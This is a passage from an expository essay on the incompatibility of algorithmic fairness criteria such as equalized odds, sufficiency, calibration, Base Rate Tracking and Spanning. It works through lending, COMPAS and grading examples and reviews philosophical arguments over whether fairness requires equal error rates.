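Equalized odds also conflicts with demographic parity (also called statistical parity). *Equalized Odds Implies Partially Equalized Outcomes Under Realistic Assumptions* (McNamara, 2019) proves the relation used earlier, that under equalized odds the gap in selection rates equals the base-rate gap multiplied by TPR − FPR. In the lending example this is 30 points × 0.6 = 18 points, the difference between approving 50% of group A and 32% of group B. The gap can be zero only if the base rates are equal or the TPR equals the FPR, in which case the decisions are no better than random selection. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak, 2026) reaches the same conclusion and gives the example of a bank that preselects 30% of mortgage applicants from each of two groups. A third of the experienced workers and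 a tenth of the young workers pay back on time. The bank also satisfies equalized odds, but only because it picks 30% of the people who pay on time and 30% of the people who don't. McNamara's formula also helps explain the conflict with calibration. Under equalized odds, imperfect decisions produce a selection-rate gap smaller than the base-rate gap (18 points rather than 30 in the lending example), whereas a calibrated score has to preserve the base-rate gap because its average in each group equals that group's base rate.

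### The same benefits with different claims

The framework of Baumann and colleagues shows why a better measure of how loans benefit people would not remove the conflict. In their Proposition B.7, the claim differentiator J is the decision, so we compare approved applicants in one group with approved applicants in the other, and refused with refused. If all four utility weights are the same in both groups, w11 ≠ w10, and w01 ≠ w00, then equal expected utility is equivalent to sufficiency.

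The proof follows the pattern of the earlier ones. The average for approved applicants is the one given earlier for predictive parity, and the average for refused applicants has the same form:

E(U ∣ D = 1, A = a) = w10 + (w11 − w10) × PPV_a,

E(U ∣ D = 0, A = a) = w00 + (w01 − w00) × FOR_a,

where FOR is the false omission rate. Setting the groups equal and dividing by the differences in brackets, which are not zero, leaves equal positive predictive values and equal false omission rates.

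The lending weights used so far (10 for a repaid loan, −5 for a default, −1 for refusing a repayer, 0 for refusing a defaulter) meet these conditions. They also meet the conditions of Proposition B.5, under which equal utility is equivalent to equalized odds when J = Y. We can therefore judge any lender by both standards using the same weights.

One lender satisfies equalized odds, with a TPR of 80% and an FPR of 20% in both groups. A second lender satisfies sufficiency, with a positive predictive value of 80% and a false omission rate of 5% in both groups. In group A, she approves 600 people, of whom 480 would repay, and refuses 400, of whom 20 would have repaid. In group B, she approves 200, of whom 160 would repay, and refuses 800, of whom 40 would have repaid.

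| Average utility | Equalized odds: A | Equalized odds: B | Sufficiency: A | Sufficiency: B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repayers | 7.8 | 7.8 | 9.56 | 7.8 |
| Defaulters | −1 | −1 | −1.2 | −0.25 |
| Approved applicants | 7 | 2.5 | 7 | 7 |
| Refused applicants | −0.2 | −0.06 | −0.05 | −0.05 |

Each lender gives equal utility to people with equal claims, but under a different view of who has equal claims. If claims depend on whether people would repay, the lender who satisfies sufficiency is unfair to group B's repayers, whose average utility is 7.8, compared with 9.56 for group A's repayers. If claims depend on which decision people received, the lender who satisfies equalized odds is unfair to group B's borrowers, whose average utility is 2.5, compared with 7 for group A's borrowers.

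Changing the weights changes the sizes of these gaps. If a default were worth −10 instead of −5, the gap between borrowers under equalized odds would grow from 4.5 to 6, with an average of 6 in group A and 0 in group B. But as long as the weights meet both sets of conditions, equal utility with J = Y still requires equalized odds and equal utility with J = D still requires sufficiency, so the proof from Bayes' rule still applies. Two people could agree on the value of every result for every applicant and still disagree about whether the lender was fair, because they disagree about which applicants have equal claims.

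Baumann and colleagues express calibration within groups by letting J be the score and setting utility to 1 for people with Y = 1 and 0 for everyone else. Calibration then requires the average utility at each score s to equal s in every group. This is stricter than the egalitarian pattern, which only requires the averages to match across groups.

Weights outside the conditions can make the two moral demands compatible, for instance by making one of them trivial. Suppose approval is worth 10 to everyone, whether or not they repay, and refusal is worth 0. Approved applicants then average 10 and refused applicants average 0 in both groups, whatever the predictive values are, so utility is unaffected by the lender's approved applicants repaying at 80% in group A and 50% in group B. If she satisfies equalized odds, she gives equal utility on both views of whose claims are equal.

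## Which weaker criteria can hold together

When base rates differ and prediction is imperfect, a lender can't have both calibration and equal average scores within each outcome class. She may still be able to keep most of one and part of the other. In *Maximal Combinations of Fairness Definitions*, Defrance and De Bie keep every criterion exact and look for the largest sets of criteria that a yes-or-no classifier can satisfy at once. A 2023 preprint of the paper lists 12 such sets among seven criteria. Other researchers weaken a criterion and ask what the lender can then keep.

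### Small violations of both

Smola and Smola prove a version of the conflict that allows for tolerances. Let c be a group's average score minus its base rate, and let the class gaps be the differences between the groups' average scores among people with Y = 1 and among people with Y = 0. Then

∣p_a − p_b∣ × mean absolute error in group a ≤ ∣c_a − c_b∣ + p_b × ∣gap for Y = 1∣ + (1 − p_b) × ∣gap for Y = 0∣.

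The mean absolute error is the average distance between a person's score and outcome, so a repayer with a score of 0.70 contributes 0.30. The right side is the sum of the violations. Its calibration term is a weak test because it depends only on average scores, not on whether each score is accurate.

Suppose the base rates are 50% and 20%, and the mean absolute error in group A is 0.3. The left side is 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, so the lender must accept violations totaling at least that much. If each group's average score equals its base rate, the class gaps must account for the full 0.09, for instance with a gap of 9 points among both repayers and defaulters. If she closes the class gaps, the average score could be 4.5 points too low in group A and 4.5 points too high in group B. She could also split the violation, with 3 points from the calibration term and class gaps of 6 points.

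In this case the weighted class gaps must total 0.18, twice the lower bound, however the lender divides that total between repayers and defaulters. The exact equation behind the inequality adds two errors, the average shortfall from 1 among repayers and the average score among defaulters. The mean absolute error is a weighted average of these two, so it is never larger than their sum, and at a base rate of 50% it is exactly half. With the four calibrated scores from the lending example, the mean absolute error in group A is 0.29, and the class gaps are 27 points for repayers and 15 for defaulters. Weighted by group B's base rate, these gaps total 0.174, twice the bound of 0.087.

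If a lender keeps the class averages equal, the calibration term it needs is proportional to the difference in base rates. If the base rates differed by 3 points instead of 30, with the same errors in group A, the lender would need a calibration term of only 1.8 points.

A decision maker can also require only one error rate to be similar across groups. Wu, Blume and Yeung (2025), in *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice*, propose minimizing a weighted error loss while keeping the difference between the groups' false negative rates within a set tolerance. The tolerance doesn't cover false positive rates, which were central to ProPublica's complaint about COMPAS.

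### Calibration with one error constraint

Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues (2017), in *On Fairness and Calibration*, keep calibration exact and equalize only one class average. To see why this is possible, recall that a calibrated score averages p in a group with base rate p. With m1 and m0 again standing for the average scores of people with Y = 1 and Y = 0, this means that

(1 − p) × m0 = p × (1 − m1).

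So within a group, m1 determines m0. In group A, where p is 50%, m0 equals 1 − m1. In group B, where p is 20%, m0 is a quarter of 1 − m1. A lender can give repayers the same average score in both groups, but then, unless prediction is perfect, the average score of defaulters will be four times as high in group A as in group B.

Pleiss and colleagues equalize the chosen error by making predictions worse in the group where it is smaller. With probability α, the lender replaces the score of a person in that group with the group's base rate. The scores stay calibrated because the choice is random. People who keep a score of 0.70 still repay at a rate of 70%, and people whose scores are replaced are a random sample of the group, so they repay at the base rate.

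Suppose the lender obtains a better score for group B. The new score is 0.80 for 200 applicants, of whom 160 would repay, and 0.05 for the other 800, of whom 40 would repay. Group B's repayers then average 0.65, compared with 0.71 for group A's repayers under the original four scores. Replacing a random two-sevenths of group A's scores with 0.50 lowers its repayers' average to 0.65 as well.

| Average score | Repayers, A | Repayers, B | Defaulters, A | Defaulters, B |
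|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.29 | 0.09 |
| After | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.09 |

The gap between the two groups' defaulters has grown from 20 points to 26. At a threshold of 0.5, the lender used to make 200 mistakes in group A. She now has no information about 286 of its members and gets half of them wrong whichever way she decides, so her mistakes in the group rise to about 286. Nobody in group B benefits. Two applicants in group A with identical files can also get different scores, 0.95 and 0.50.

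A cleverer method would not help on these measures, because any calibrated score that gives group A's repayers an average of 0.65 must give its defaulters an average of 0.35. The lender can avoid the loss only by predicting better in group B. Sometimes better prediction there is the only way to make the repayers' averages match. Under the original scores, group B's repayers averaged 0.44, and even if the lender discarded every score in group A, its repayers would still average 0.50.

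### Sufficiency with the smallest departure from separation

In *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores*, Benger and Ligett (2026) start from calibrated scores and require the decisions to satisfy sufficiency, so that approved applicants repay at the same rate in both groups, and refused applicants would have too. A single threshold on a calibrated score usually fails this test, as the previous section showed. They find all the decision rules that pass it and choose the one closest to equalized odds.

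Each group's positive predictive value (PPV) can be plotted against its false omission rate (FOR). For a fixed number of approvals, the lender gets the highest PPV and the lowest FOR by approving people from the highest score downwards, with a lottery at the last score if she can't approve everyone who has it. She can reach every point on the straight line from there to (p, p), where approved and refused applicants would both repay at the group's overall rate p, by mixing this rule with a lottery across the whole group. Repeating this for every number of approvals gives the region of points that the group can reach.

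Sufficiency requires both groups to share one point, which must lie where their regions overlap. Benger and Ligett prove that the rule with the lowest expected loss and the rule with the smallest departure from separation both lie on the outer edge of the overlap. Their algorithm solves a quadratic equation on each piece of that edge. Most points on the edge are inside one group's region, and the lender can reach those only by using a lottery in that group.

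They measure the departure from separation by comparing the approval rate for each person's group and outcome with the rate for everyone with that outcome, then averaging the differences over all people. They tested the method on FICO scores and COMPAS, using only white and Black people. In the COMPAS rows, Y = 1 means reoffending.

| Rule | PPV | FOR | Accuracy | Departure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
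| FICO, threshold of 0.5 | 91% white, 79% Black | 20% white, 13% Black | 88.2% | |
| FICO, most accurate under sufficiency | 91% | 23% | 86.8% | |
| FICO, closest to separation | 93% | 26% | 86.6% | 0.070 |
| COMPAS, threshold of 0.5 | 66% white, 68% Black | 33% white, 36% Black | 66.3% | |
| COMPAS, most accurate under sufficiency | 64% | 33% | 65.6% | |
| COMPAS, closest to separation | 68% | 36% | 65.3% | 0.146 |

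Sufficiency costs less than two points of accuracy in both cases, and moving to the rule closest to separation costs almost nothing more. (For COMPAS, Benger and Ligett assume that each score means the same risk for both races, which is only roughly true.)

The rule that satisfies sufficiency and comes closest to separation can still be far from separation. In the last COMPAS row, Black defendants keep the PPV and FOR they had under the ordinary threshold, so only the decisions about white defendants change. Matching those values means labeling fewer white defendants high risk, which lowers their TPR and FPR. Both rates were already lower than those of Black defendants, so enforcing sufficiency widens both error gaps, even under the rule chosen to keep them small.

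The result is even worse in the four-score lending example. At a threshold of 0.5, 20% of the people the lender refuses in group A would have repaid. To match this in group B, she has to refuse a set of people who would repay at the same rate. Group B as a whole repays at 20%, so she can refuse everyone in it. Sufficiency then holds, because group B has no approved applicants to compare. Of all the rules that satisfy sufficiency with these scores, this one makes the fewest mistakes (400, compared with 350 under the single threshold) and departs least from separation on Benger and Ligett's measure (0.18).

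Benger and Ligett treat rules that refuse a whole group as degenerate and set them aside, but the lender can come as close as she likes to refusing everyone in group B by approving only a handful of them. To lend to group B in earnest, she could approve about 699 people in group A and 126 in group B, with a PPV of 66% and an FOR of 13% in both groups. She would then make about 440 mistakes, the TPRs would be 92% and 41%, and the departure would be 0.20. This rule scores worse on the measure than one that gives group B no loans, partly because the measure counts every person equally and most people in the example are defaulters.

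With more than two groups, all the regions have to share a point, and Benger and Ligett expect this to happen less often as the number of groups grows. When exact equality is impossible, they suggest minimizing the differences in PPV and FOR between groups.

### Calibrated scores with equalized decisions

The lender can also require calibration in the score and equalized odds in the decisions. Reich and Vijaykumar (2021), in *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness*, study when a calibrated score can produce equal error rates at a single cutoff for both groups.

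A simple case comes from the lender who approves 80% of repayers and 20% of defaulters in each group. She can turn the repayment rates after each decision, worked out earlier, into scores:

| | Score if approved | Score if refused |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Group B | 0.50 | 0.059 |

The scores are calibrated, since each equals the repayment rate of the people who receive it. Applying any single cutoff between 0.20 and 0.50 to everyone reproduces her original decisions, so equalized odds holds as well.

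This is consistent with the theorem of Kleinberg and colleagues, which concerns a score's calibration and its average within each class. Repayers here average 0.68 in group A and 0.41 in group B, so the score fails the balance conditions. It is also consistent with Chouldechova's result about decisions, because the decisions fail predictive parity, at 80% and 50%. Under Camp's theorem, a calibrated score gives unequal error rates at any useful single cutoff if group A becomes steadily more common as the score rises. That theorem doesn't apply here because the groups alternate in this table.

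The arrangement can fail if the cutoff changes, though. A lender for whom defaults are more expensive might use a cutoff of 0.6, and she would refuse everyone in group B while still approving half of group A. The score also has to be coarse. If the lender could see that some people in group B with a score of 0.50 repay at 90% and others at 30%, she would have a reason to treat them differently, and the error rates would change. So the method is better suited to an institution that controls both the score and the cutoff than to one that publishes scores for others to use.

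### Base Rate Tracking

Calibration may be too strong a requirement. In 2022 the philosopher Benjamin Eva proposed a weaker one, Base Rate Tracking, which requires the average score minus the base rate to be the same in every group. The idea is that average scores should differ between groups only as much as their base rates do.

In *An Impossibility Theorem for Base Rate Tracking and Equalised Odds*, Stewart, Eva and colleagues (2024) give an example with two groups of three people. One group has a base rate of 2/3 and everyone in it has a score of 5/6. The other has a base rate of 1/3 and everyone in it has a score of 1/2. The average score is 1/6 above the base rate in both groups, so Base Rate Tracking holds and calibration fails. Calibration implies Base Rate Tracking because it makes the average score equal the base rate in every group.

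COMPAS's labels also fail the weaker test. By ProPublica's counts, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended, a difference of 12 points, but 59% and 35% got a higher-risk label, a difference of 24 points.

Stewart and colleagues prove that Base Rate Tracking still conflicts with equalized odds, which they define through class averages. Splitting a group's average score by outcome gives

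average score − p = m0 − p × (m0 + 1 − m1).

Equal class averages make m0 and m1 the same in both groups. Base Rate Tracking makes the left side the same, so

p_a × (m0 + 1 − m1) = p_b × (m0 + 1 − m1).

Either the base rates are equal or the bracket is zero, and the bracket is zero only for a perfect score. The calibration term in Smola and Smola's inequality measures Base Rate Tracking, so the trade-offs worked out above apply directly to that criterion.

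Eva suggested that a ratio might work where a difference doesn't. Ratio Base Rate Tracking requires the average score divided by the base rate to be the same in every group. Stewart and colleagues state without proof that this version conflicts with equalized odds in all the same cases, but there is an exception. Under equal class averages, the ratio is m0/p + m1 − m0, which is the same in both groups if m0 is zero. A lender who approves 60% of repayers and no defaulters in each group therefore satisfies both criteria, even though her decisions are imperfect and the base rates differ. This exception has little practical use because she would have to identify applicants who are certain to repay.

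### Spanning

Nielsen and Stewart (2024), in *New Possibilities for Fair Algorithms*, weaken calibration differently. Their criterion, Spanning, requires each group's base rate to lie between the group's lowest and highest scores. If 40% of a group reoffend and nobody in it has a score below 0.5, the scores overstate the group's risk and Spanning fails. Calibrated scores always satisfy Spanning, because their average within each group equals that group's base rate, and an average always lies between the lowest and highest values.

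Unlike Base Rate Tracking, Spanning is compatible with equalized odds. In Nielsen and Stewart's simplest example, each group has three people, and everyone with Y = 1 scores 2/3 while everyone with Y = 0 scores 1/3.

| | People with Y = 1 | Base rate | Range of scores | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 1 of 3 | 1/3 | 1/3 to 2/3 | 4/9 |
| Group 2 | 2 of 3 | 2/3 | 1/3 to 2/3 | 5/9 |

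Separation holds exactly, and each base rate is at the edge of its group's range. The average score is too high in group 1 and too low in group 2. This violates Base Rate Tracking but not Spanning.

These scores distinguish the two outcomes perfectly, but Spanning doesn't require that. For yes-or-no decisions, the range runs from 0 to 1 if a group contains at least one approval and one refusal. The lender who approves 80% of repayers and 20% of defaulters in each group therefore satisfies Spanning.

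One objection is that almost any other lender also satisfies Spanning. Nielsen and Stewart reply that they propose Spanning as a necessary condition for fairness, to use alongside equalized odds, and that nobody can guarantee both without knowing the outcomes. This last claim is true if equalized odds must hold exactly in a finite group. But a lender who tosses a coin for every application will almost certainly satisfy Spanning, and will satisfy equalized odds on average, without knowing anything about the applicants. She would fail calibration, because the applicants she approves repay at the same rate as those she refuses.

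Spanning can also rank sets of scores oddly. A set fails if every score is slightly above the group's base rate, but a set that is much too high on average passes if one person has a low score. Nielsen and Stewart accept that both sets may be unfair. In Spanning's favor, they argue that if it held for every possible group, including groups of one person, every score would have to be perfect. This is because a single person's base rate is 0 or 1, and the range is just that person's score. They regard perfect prediction as an attractive ideal for a fairness criterion to lead to, but the argument is of little help to an auditor, who normally compares a handful of large groups.

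### Comparing matched people

The conflict depends on unequal base rates, so it would disappear if the people being compared had equal base rates. *Causal models and algorithmic fairness* (Beigang, 2023) proposes modifying both equalized odds and predictive parity to compare such people. The modified criteria use matching, a method from causal inference that pairs members of one group with similar members of the other.

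Suppose 80% of applicants with a steady job repay and 5% of the others do, in both groups. In group A, 600 of 1,000 applicants have a steady job, and in group B, 200 of 1,000 do. The lender approves everyone with a steady job. Sufficiency holds, but the TPR is 96% in group A and 80% in group B, and the FPR is 24% in group A and 5% in group B.

If the applicants are matched by job, each group can supply 200 people with a steady job and 400 without. In each matched group, 180 of the 600 people would repay, the TPR is 89% and the FPR is 9.5%. The PPV is still 80% and the FOR is still 5%. All the criteria therefore hold together in the matched groups, with the lender's decisions unchanged.

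The matched comparison leaves out 400 people with steady jobs in group A and 400 people without them in group B, who are the reason the groups differ. In the full population, a repayer in group B still has a lower chance of a loan than one in group A. If members of group B have fewer steady jobs because employers discriminate against them, the modified criteria do not measure the effect on their loans. Much of the moral judgment previously needed to choose between criteria is now needed to decide which differences between the groups are legitimate grounds for matching.

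Honenberger, Ola and colleagues (2024), in *Effects of Matching on Evaluation of Accuracy, Fairness, and Fairness Impossibility*, applied matching to 8,732 COMPAS records of Black and white defendants. They drew 1,000 pairs with the same sex, age, number of prior convictions and charge, and another 1,000 pairs for which age and prior convictions only had to fall in the same broad category.

| Sample | FPR gap | FNR gap | PPV gap | More than one prior conviction |
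|---|---|---|---|---|
| All records | 22.4 points | 20.0 points | 5.1 points | 51% |
| Exact pairs | 8.4 points | 5.5 points | 2.6 points | 20% |
| Pairs by category | 12.5 points | 17.0 points | 7.2 points | 75% |

The error gaps shrank under both methods, but none vanished, and the PPV gap grew when the pairs were matched by category. Black defendants still had the higher false positive rate in every sample. Honenberger and colleagues take this to support the charge that COMPAS has unequal error rates, although the original figures may have overstated the gaps.

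The last column is a reason for caution. Exact pairs are easiest to find among people with short records, so the matched sample contains far fewer defendants with several convictions than the courts see. Some records also appear up to seven times among the exact pairs and up to ten times among the others. Honenberger and colleagues warn that matching can introduce its own biases and can't correct for differences the data don't record.

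## Does fairness require equal error rates?

When base rates differ and prediction is imperfect, a decision maker can't have both equalized odds and sufficiency, so choosing between them takes a moral argument. People who say that fairness requires equal error rates can mean different things. Fleisher, in *Algorithmic Fairness Criteria as Evidence*, points out that auditors who call a system unfair because it violates a criterion treat that criterion as necessary for fairness, while engineers who impose a criterion during training treat it as enough. Fleisher thinks both are mistaken, and that satisfying or violating a criterion is only evidence of whether a system is fair.

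Is every procedure with unequal error rates unfair? Are unequal error rates a reason to suspect unfairness? Does forcing the rates to match make a procedure fairer? These three questions can have different answers. Fleisher compares unequal error rates to a suspect's fingerprints on a murder weapon, which are evidence of guilt even though a murderer can wear gloves and an innocent person's weapon can be stolen. Forcing the rates to match may not make a procedure fairer, just as wiping off the fingerprints would not make a guilty suspect innocent.

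### Equal claims and equal prospects

*Fair equality of chances for prediction-based decisions* (Loi, Herlitz and Heidari, 2023) describes a fallible teacher who grades 303 papers by Buddhist students and 303 by Muslim students. Each paper deserves either an A or a B.

| | A papers that get an A | B papers that get an A |
|---|---|---|
| Buddhist students | 2 of 102 | 1 of 201 |
| Muslim students | 200 of 201 | 100 of 102 |

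For both religions, two thirds of the As and two thirds of the Bs are correct, so sufficiency holds exactly. Yet 98% of the Muslim students who write a B paper get an A, while 2% of the Buddhist students who write an A paper do.

Loi and colleagues object to such results with a principle they call fair equality of chances. It requires that people with equal claims have the same expected utility, whichever socially salient group they belong to. A group is socially salient if it matters to how people interact across much of social life. The formula is the same as the egalitarian pattern in Baumann and colleagues' framework, but Loi and colleagues use it to separate injustice from unfairness. An outcome is unjust whenever equally deserving people get different results, and every imperfect procedure produces some unjust outcomes. The procedure is unfair if those outcomes affect one socially salient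 group more than others.

Suppose a court convicts innocent people born on odd dates more often than innocent people born on even dates. The extra convictions are unjust, but the procedure may still be fair. If the court convicts 30% of innocent Black men and 20% of innocent white men, Loi and colleagues consider the procedure unfair in at least one respect, even if the difference is caused by another trait, provided that trait is robustly correlated with race. They base this principle on intuition and on how well it fits judgments about particular cases. They claim only that it is necessary for procedural fairness, which may have other requirements.

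Hertweck, Heitz and Loi (2024) reach a similar position from the idea of approximate justice, since they also check whether people in one group fall further short of getting what they deserve.

### Whether claims depend on the outcome or the decision

Whether fair equality of chances favors equalized odds depends on J, the feature that gives people equal claims, and on what benefits them.

Loi and colleagues give the example of a city that offers cash to keep children in school. Y = 1 means that a child would leave school early without the cash, and they assume that only these children should get it and that it is worth the same to every recipient. Claims then depend on the outcome and the benefit is the decision, so the principle requires equalized odds. If Black children are more likely to leave school, white recipients will on average need the cash less than Black recipients. Loi and colleagues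 admit that this is counterintuitive, but say that violating either criterion has counterintuitive results.

Loi and colleagues illustrate sufficiency with a company that lets amateurs drive a Formula 1 circuit and advises the riskier ones not to race. They assume that drivers the company advises to race have a claim to survive, while drivers who ignore a warning do not. A driver's claim then depends on the company's advice, the benefit is survival, and the principle requires drivers who got the same advice to face the same risk of death in every group. Loi and colleagues use this moral theory only as an illustration and concede that it isn't fully plausible. They think insurance is a better case, because people who pay the same premium plausibly deserve the same expected benefits.

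In these examples, the decision is advice or a price that people act on. A loan refusal is different. If claims depended on the lender's decision, a refused applicant could compare herself only with other refused applicants, and so could never object to having been refused. That is a strong reason to judge loan or detention decisions by some feature that people have before the decision.

Loi and colleagues say that the principle amounts to equalized odds only if the decision is the benefit. That condition is stricter than necessary, because by Proposition B.5 the equivalence also holds when the same decision is worth different amounts to repayers and defaulters, as long as the weights are the same in both groups and the decision matters to each class.

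The formula comes from the economists Lefranc and colleagues (2009), who wanted to express the philosopher John Rawls's idea of equality of opportunity mathematically. Rawls held that people with the same talent and the same willingness to use it should have the same prospects, whatever class they were born into. In a Rawlsian reading of equalized odds, the true outcome stands in for talent and effort. Heidari, Loi and colleagues (2019) had already linked fairness criteria to equality of opportunity, but Loi and colleagues consider that approach too narrow because only accountability can justify inequality under it. Under their own principle, need or contribution can also justify inequality.

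The Rawlsian reading fails if injustice has already shaped the outcome. *Fairness and Machine Fairness* warns that equalized odds can miss unfairness when a protected attribute affects people's qualifications. If employers' discrimination is why only 20% of group B would repay, a lender can satisfy equalized odds and still pass on the effects of that discrimination.

### Equal rates and equal chances

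The philosopher Sune Holm defends both separation and sufficiency using John Broome's theory of fairness. For Broome, when people have equally strong claims to something that can't be divided equally, fairness requires giving each the same chance of getting it, as a lottery does. Equal true positive rates may seem to give people who would repay a loan the same chance of getting one.

According to Loi and colleagues, Castro and Loi reply that equal group rates are compatible with very different chances for individuals. In the lending example with a threshold of 0.5, a repayer in group A who scores 0.70 is certain to get a loan and one who scores 0.30 is certain not to. The TPR of 80% is the share of repayers who get loans, not any particular repayer's chance of getting one. Broome's theory would require a lottery among all repayers, which the lender can't hold because she doesn't know who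 they are. In *Broomean(ish) Algorithmic Fairness?*, Castro agrees that Holm's application of the theory appears fatally flawed, but tries to save the insight that the theory can guide the choice of fairness criteria.

Fair equality of chances avoids the problem by comparing the prospects of a typical member of each group, but as a result it no longer guarantees anything to an individual repayer.

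### Belief and action

Hellman (2020) argues in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* that calibration mainly concerns what to believe, while fairness usually concerns what to do. What we should do also depends on how bad each possible mistake would be. A doctor may think it very unlikely that a baby has rabies and still recommend treatment, because untreated rabies is fatal. A juror who is 75% sure that John punched Bill should find John liable in a civil case but acquit him in a criminal one.

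Hellman therefore proposes error ratio parity, which requires the FPR divided by the false negative rate to be the same in each group. On ProPublica's counts, COMPAS has a ratio of 1.6 for Black defendants and 0.5 for white defendants. Its errors seem to be balanced as if missing a dangerous person were worse when the defendant is Black, and wrongly flagging a harmless one were worse when the defendant is white. Hellman compares this to requiring proof beyond reasonable doubt for white defendants only.

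She then concedes that the appearance is misleading, because the ratio depends on everyone who is assessed, including people with much more or much less evidence against them. If the police arrested the first hundred people they met on the street, the ratio would change even if the courts kept the same standard of proof. Hellman concludes that an unequal ratio is a reason to investigate but is not unfair in itself.

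An unequal ratio might reflect biased data, such as arrest records that depend on where the police patrol. It might also mean that using accurate data compounds an earlier injustice. Suppose Black defendants left school early because their schools were worse, and leaving early predicts reoffending. A tool that uses education would then treat them worse because they had already been treated badly. In both cases, Hellman thinks a large disparity justifies spending more on checking the data and hesitating before using them.

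Her argument supports a weaker condition than equalized odds. If both error rates are 10% in one group and 30% in the other, the ratio between the two rates is the same in each group, but members of the second group face three times the risk of error.

The division between belief and action is also less sharp than it seems. Long (2020), in *Fairness in machine learning*, imagines a risk score of 8 that means an 80% chance of rearrest for white defendants and 60% for Black defendants. If judges don't know this and detain everyone who scores 8, they can expect to detain 20% of those white defendants and 40% of those Black defendants unnecessarily. Miscalibration has the same effect here as setting a lower threshold for Black defendants.

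### Hedden's coins

In *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, Hedden (2021) argues that equal error rates are not necessary for fairness. He imagines giving each person a random coin and then assigning them at random to one of two rooms. Each coin is labeled with its true chance of landing heads. A predictor uses the label as the person's score and predicts heads if the score is above 0.5.

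| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Labels | 12 at 0.75, 8 at 0.125 | 10 at 0.6, 10 at 0.4 |
| People whose coin lands heads | 10 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| FPR | 30% | 40% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 40% |
| Positive predictive value | 75% | 60% |

The argument has four steps:

1. The predictor is perfectly fair. It uses only the label, which doesn't depend on the room, and no other method would predict better.
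2. Its false positive and false negative rates differ between the rooms.
3. If equal error rates were necessary for fairness, no fair predictor could have unequal ones.
4. So equal error rates are not necessary for fairness.

The same predictor violates ten of the eleven criteria that Hedden considers, including predictive parity, and satisfies only calibration within groups. Unequal base rates can't explain these violations, because the base rates are equal. Because the predictor seems perfectly fair, Hedden also rejects the weaker claim that unequal error rates are always unfair to some degree.

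His claim is only about whether predictions are unfair to individuals because of their group. He allows that a fair prediction can lead to an unfair decision, and that a violation may be evidence of unfairness.

The example is also extremely unlikely. If we divided these 40 people at random into two rooms of 20, the chance of getting exactly this arrangement would be about one in 138 billion. The argument still holds, since one possible case is enough to show that a condition isn't necessary. But random assignment would give large groups nearly the same mix of labels and error rates. So an auditor who finds a persistent gap in error rates between large groups can conclude that the groups differ in some way, but not that the predictor is unfair.

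### People far from the threshold

Hedden's rooms illustrate a more general objection called infra-marginality, which he takes from *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*. Marginal applicants are the ones close to the threshold, where a slightly different standard would change the decision. The others are infra-marginal. For a lender, the argument is:

1. A lender treats two groups alike if the least creditworthy applicant she approves is equally creditworthy in both.
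2. Error rates are averages over everyone with the same outcome, including applicants far from the threshold.
3. Groups can contain different proportions of clear and doubtful cases.
4. So a lender who treats the groups alike can have unequal error rates, and equalizing them can force her to treat equally creditworthy people differently.

In the example with four calibrated scores, a threshold of 0.5 gives group B an FPR of 3.1% and a TPR of 37.5%. If 800 more people from group B apply, all certain to default, and the lender refuses them all, the FPR falls to 1.6%. If 100 more people from the group apply, all certain to repay, and all get loans, the TPR rises to 58%. The lender has not changed the threshold, and every original applicant gets the same decision as before.

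*The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* adds that formal fairness criteria can harm the groups they are meant to protect. In its college admissions example, several popular criteria lead to a student body that is less diverse and less academically prepared than one the college could admit by pursuing diversity and academic preparation directly.

The weak point in the argument is the lender's measure of creditworthiness. Fleisher repeats an example from Eva in which a bank scores mortgage applicants by zip code alone. Within each zip code, Black and white applicants default at similar rates, so the score is calibrated. But more Black applicants live in poorer areas, and the bank chose the score to exclude them. The bank can apply one threshold to everyone and still discriminate. Creditworthy Black applicants would get loans less often than creditworthy white ones, and we could detect this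 by comparing error rates but not by checking calibration.

### Long's argument from preference

Long's main example is a course with two sections of 30 students. As before, the teacher is fallible and each paper deserves an A or a B. But a "positive" is now a B grade, so a false positive is a paper that deserves an A but gets a B.

| | Section 1 | Section 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers that deserve an A | 20 | 10 |
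| Papers that deserve a B | 10 | 20 |
| B grades given | 10 | 20 |
| B grades that are wrong | 2 | 4 |
| FPR | 2 of 20 (10%) | 4 of 10 (40%) |

Filbert, a student in section 2, writes an A paper and gets a B. He complains that his section made him four times as likely to get the wrong grade. Long replies that 20% of B grades are wrong in both sections, so Filbert would have faced the same risk in section 1. The argument runs:

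1. A higher FPR in your group gives you no reason to wish that you belonged to another group.
2. If a disparity gives you no such reason, it gives you no complaint of procedural unfairness.
3. If no member of a group has such a complaint, the disparity isn't enough to make the procedure unfair to that group.
4. So an unequal FPR is not enough to make a procedure unfair to a group.

Long's 20% is the chance that a B grade is wrong. But Filbert knows that his paper deserved an A, and 10% of such papers got a B in section 1, compared with 40% in section 2. By Long's numbers, 18 of the 20 A grades in section 1 are correct but only 6 of the 10 in section 2, a difference he doesn't discuss. Sufficiency therefore fails, even though predictive parity holds for B grades.

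A better defense of step 1 is that the teacher would have given Filbert's paper the same grade in either section. This is true if she ignores the section when grading. The FPRs could then differ only because the A papers in section 2 happened to be harder to recognize.

Step 1 fails if she does consider the section. Suppose Filbert's paper is equally typical of A papers and B papers. Two thirds of the papers in section 1 deserve an A, so she would estimate a one-third chance that this one deserves a B. In section 2, she would estimate a two-thirds chance. Both estimates can be calibrated, and she can apply the same 50% threshold to both. Yet the paper gets an A in section 1 and a B in section 2, so Filbert has a clear reason to prefer section 1.

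Long could answer that Filbert's complaint is about the use of his section, not the error rate. But calibration sometimes requires using the group. In Hedden's example, the coins have no labels, and each coin has a 0.1 chance of heads in room A and a 0.3 chance in room B. A predictor can be calibrated within each room only if it uses the room a coin is in. If calibration and the requirement to ignore group membership really conflict, Hedden is inclined to keep calibration.

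### Long's argument from bad recommendations

Long also argues from what equal FPRs would require:

1. If an unequal FPR were unfair, fairness would always give us some reason to raise the threshold for the group with the higher base rate or lower it for the other group.
2. Fairness does not always give us such a reason.
3. So an unequal FPR is not in itself unfair.

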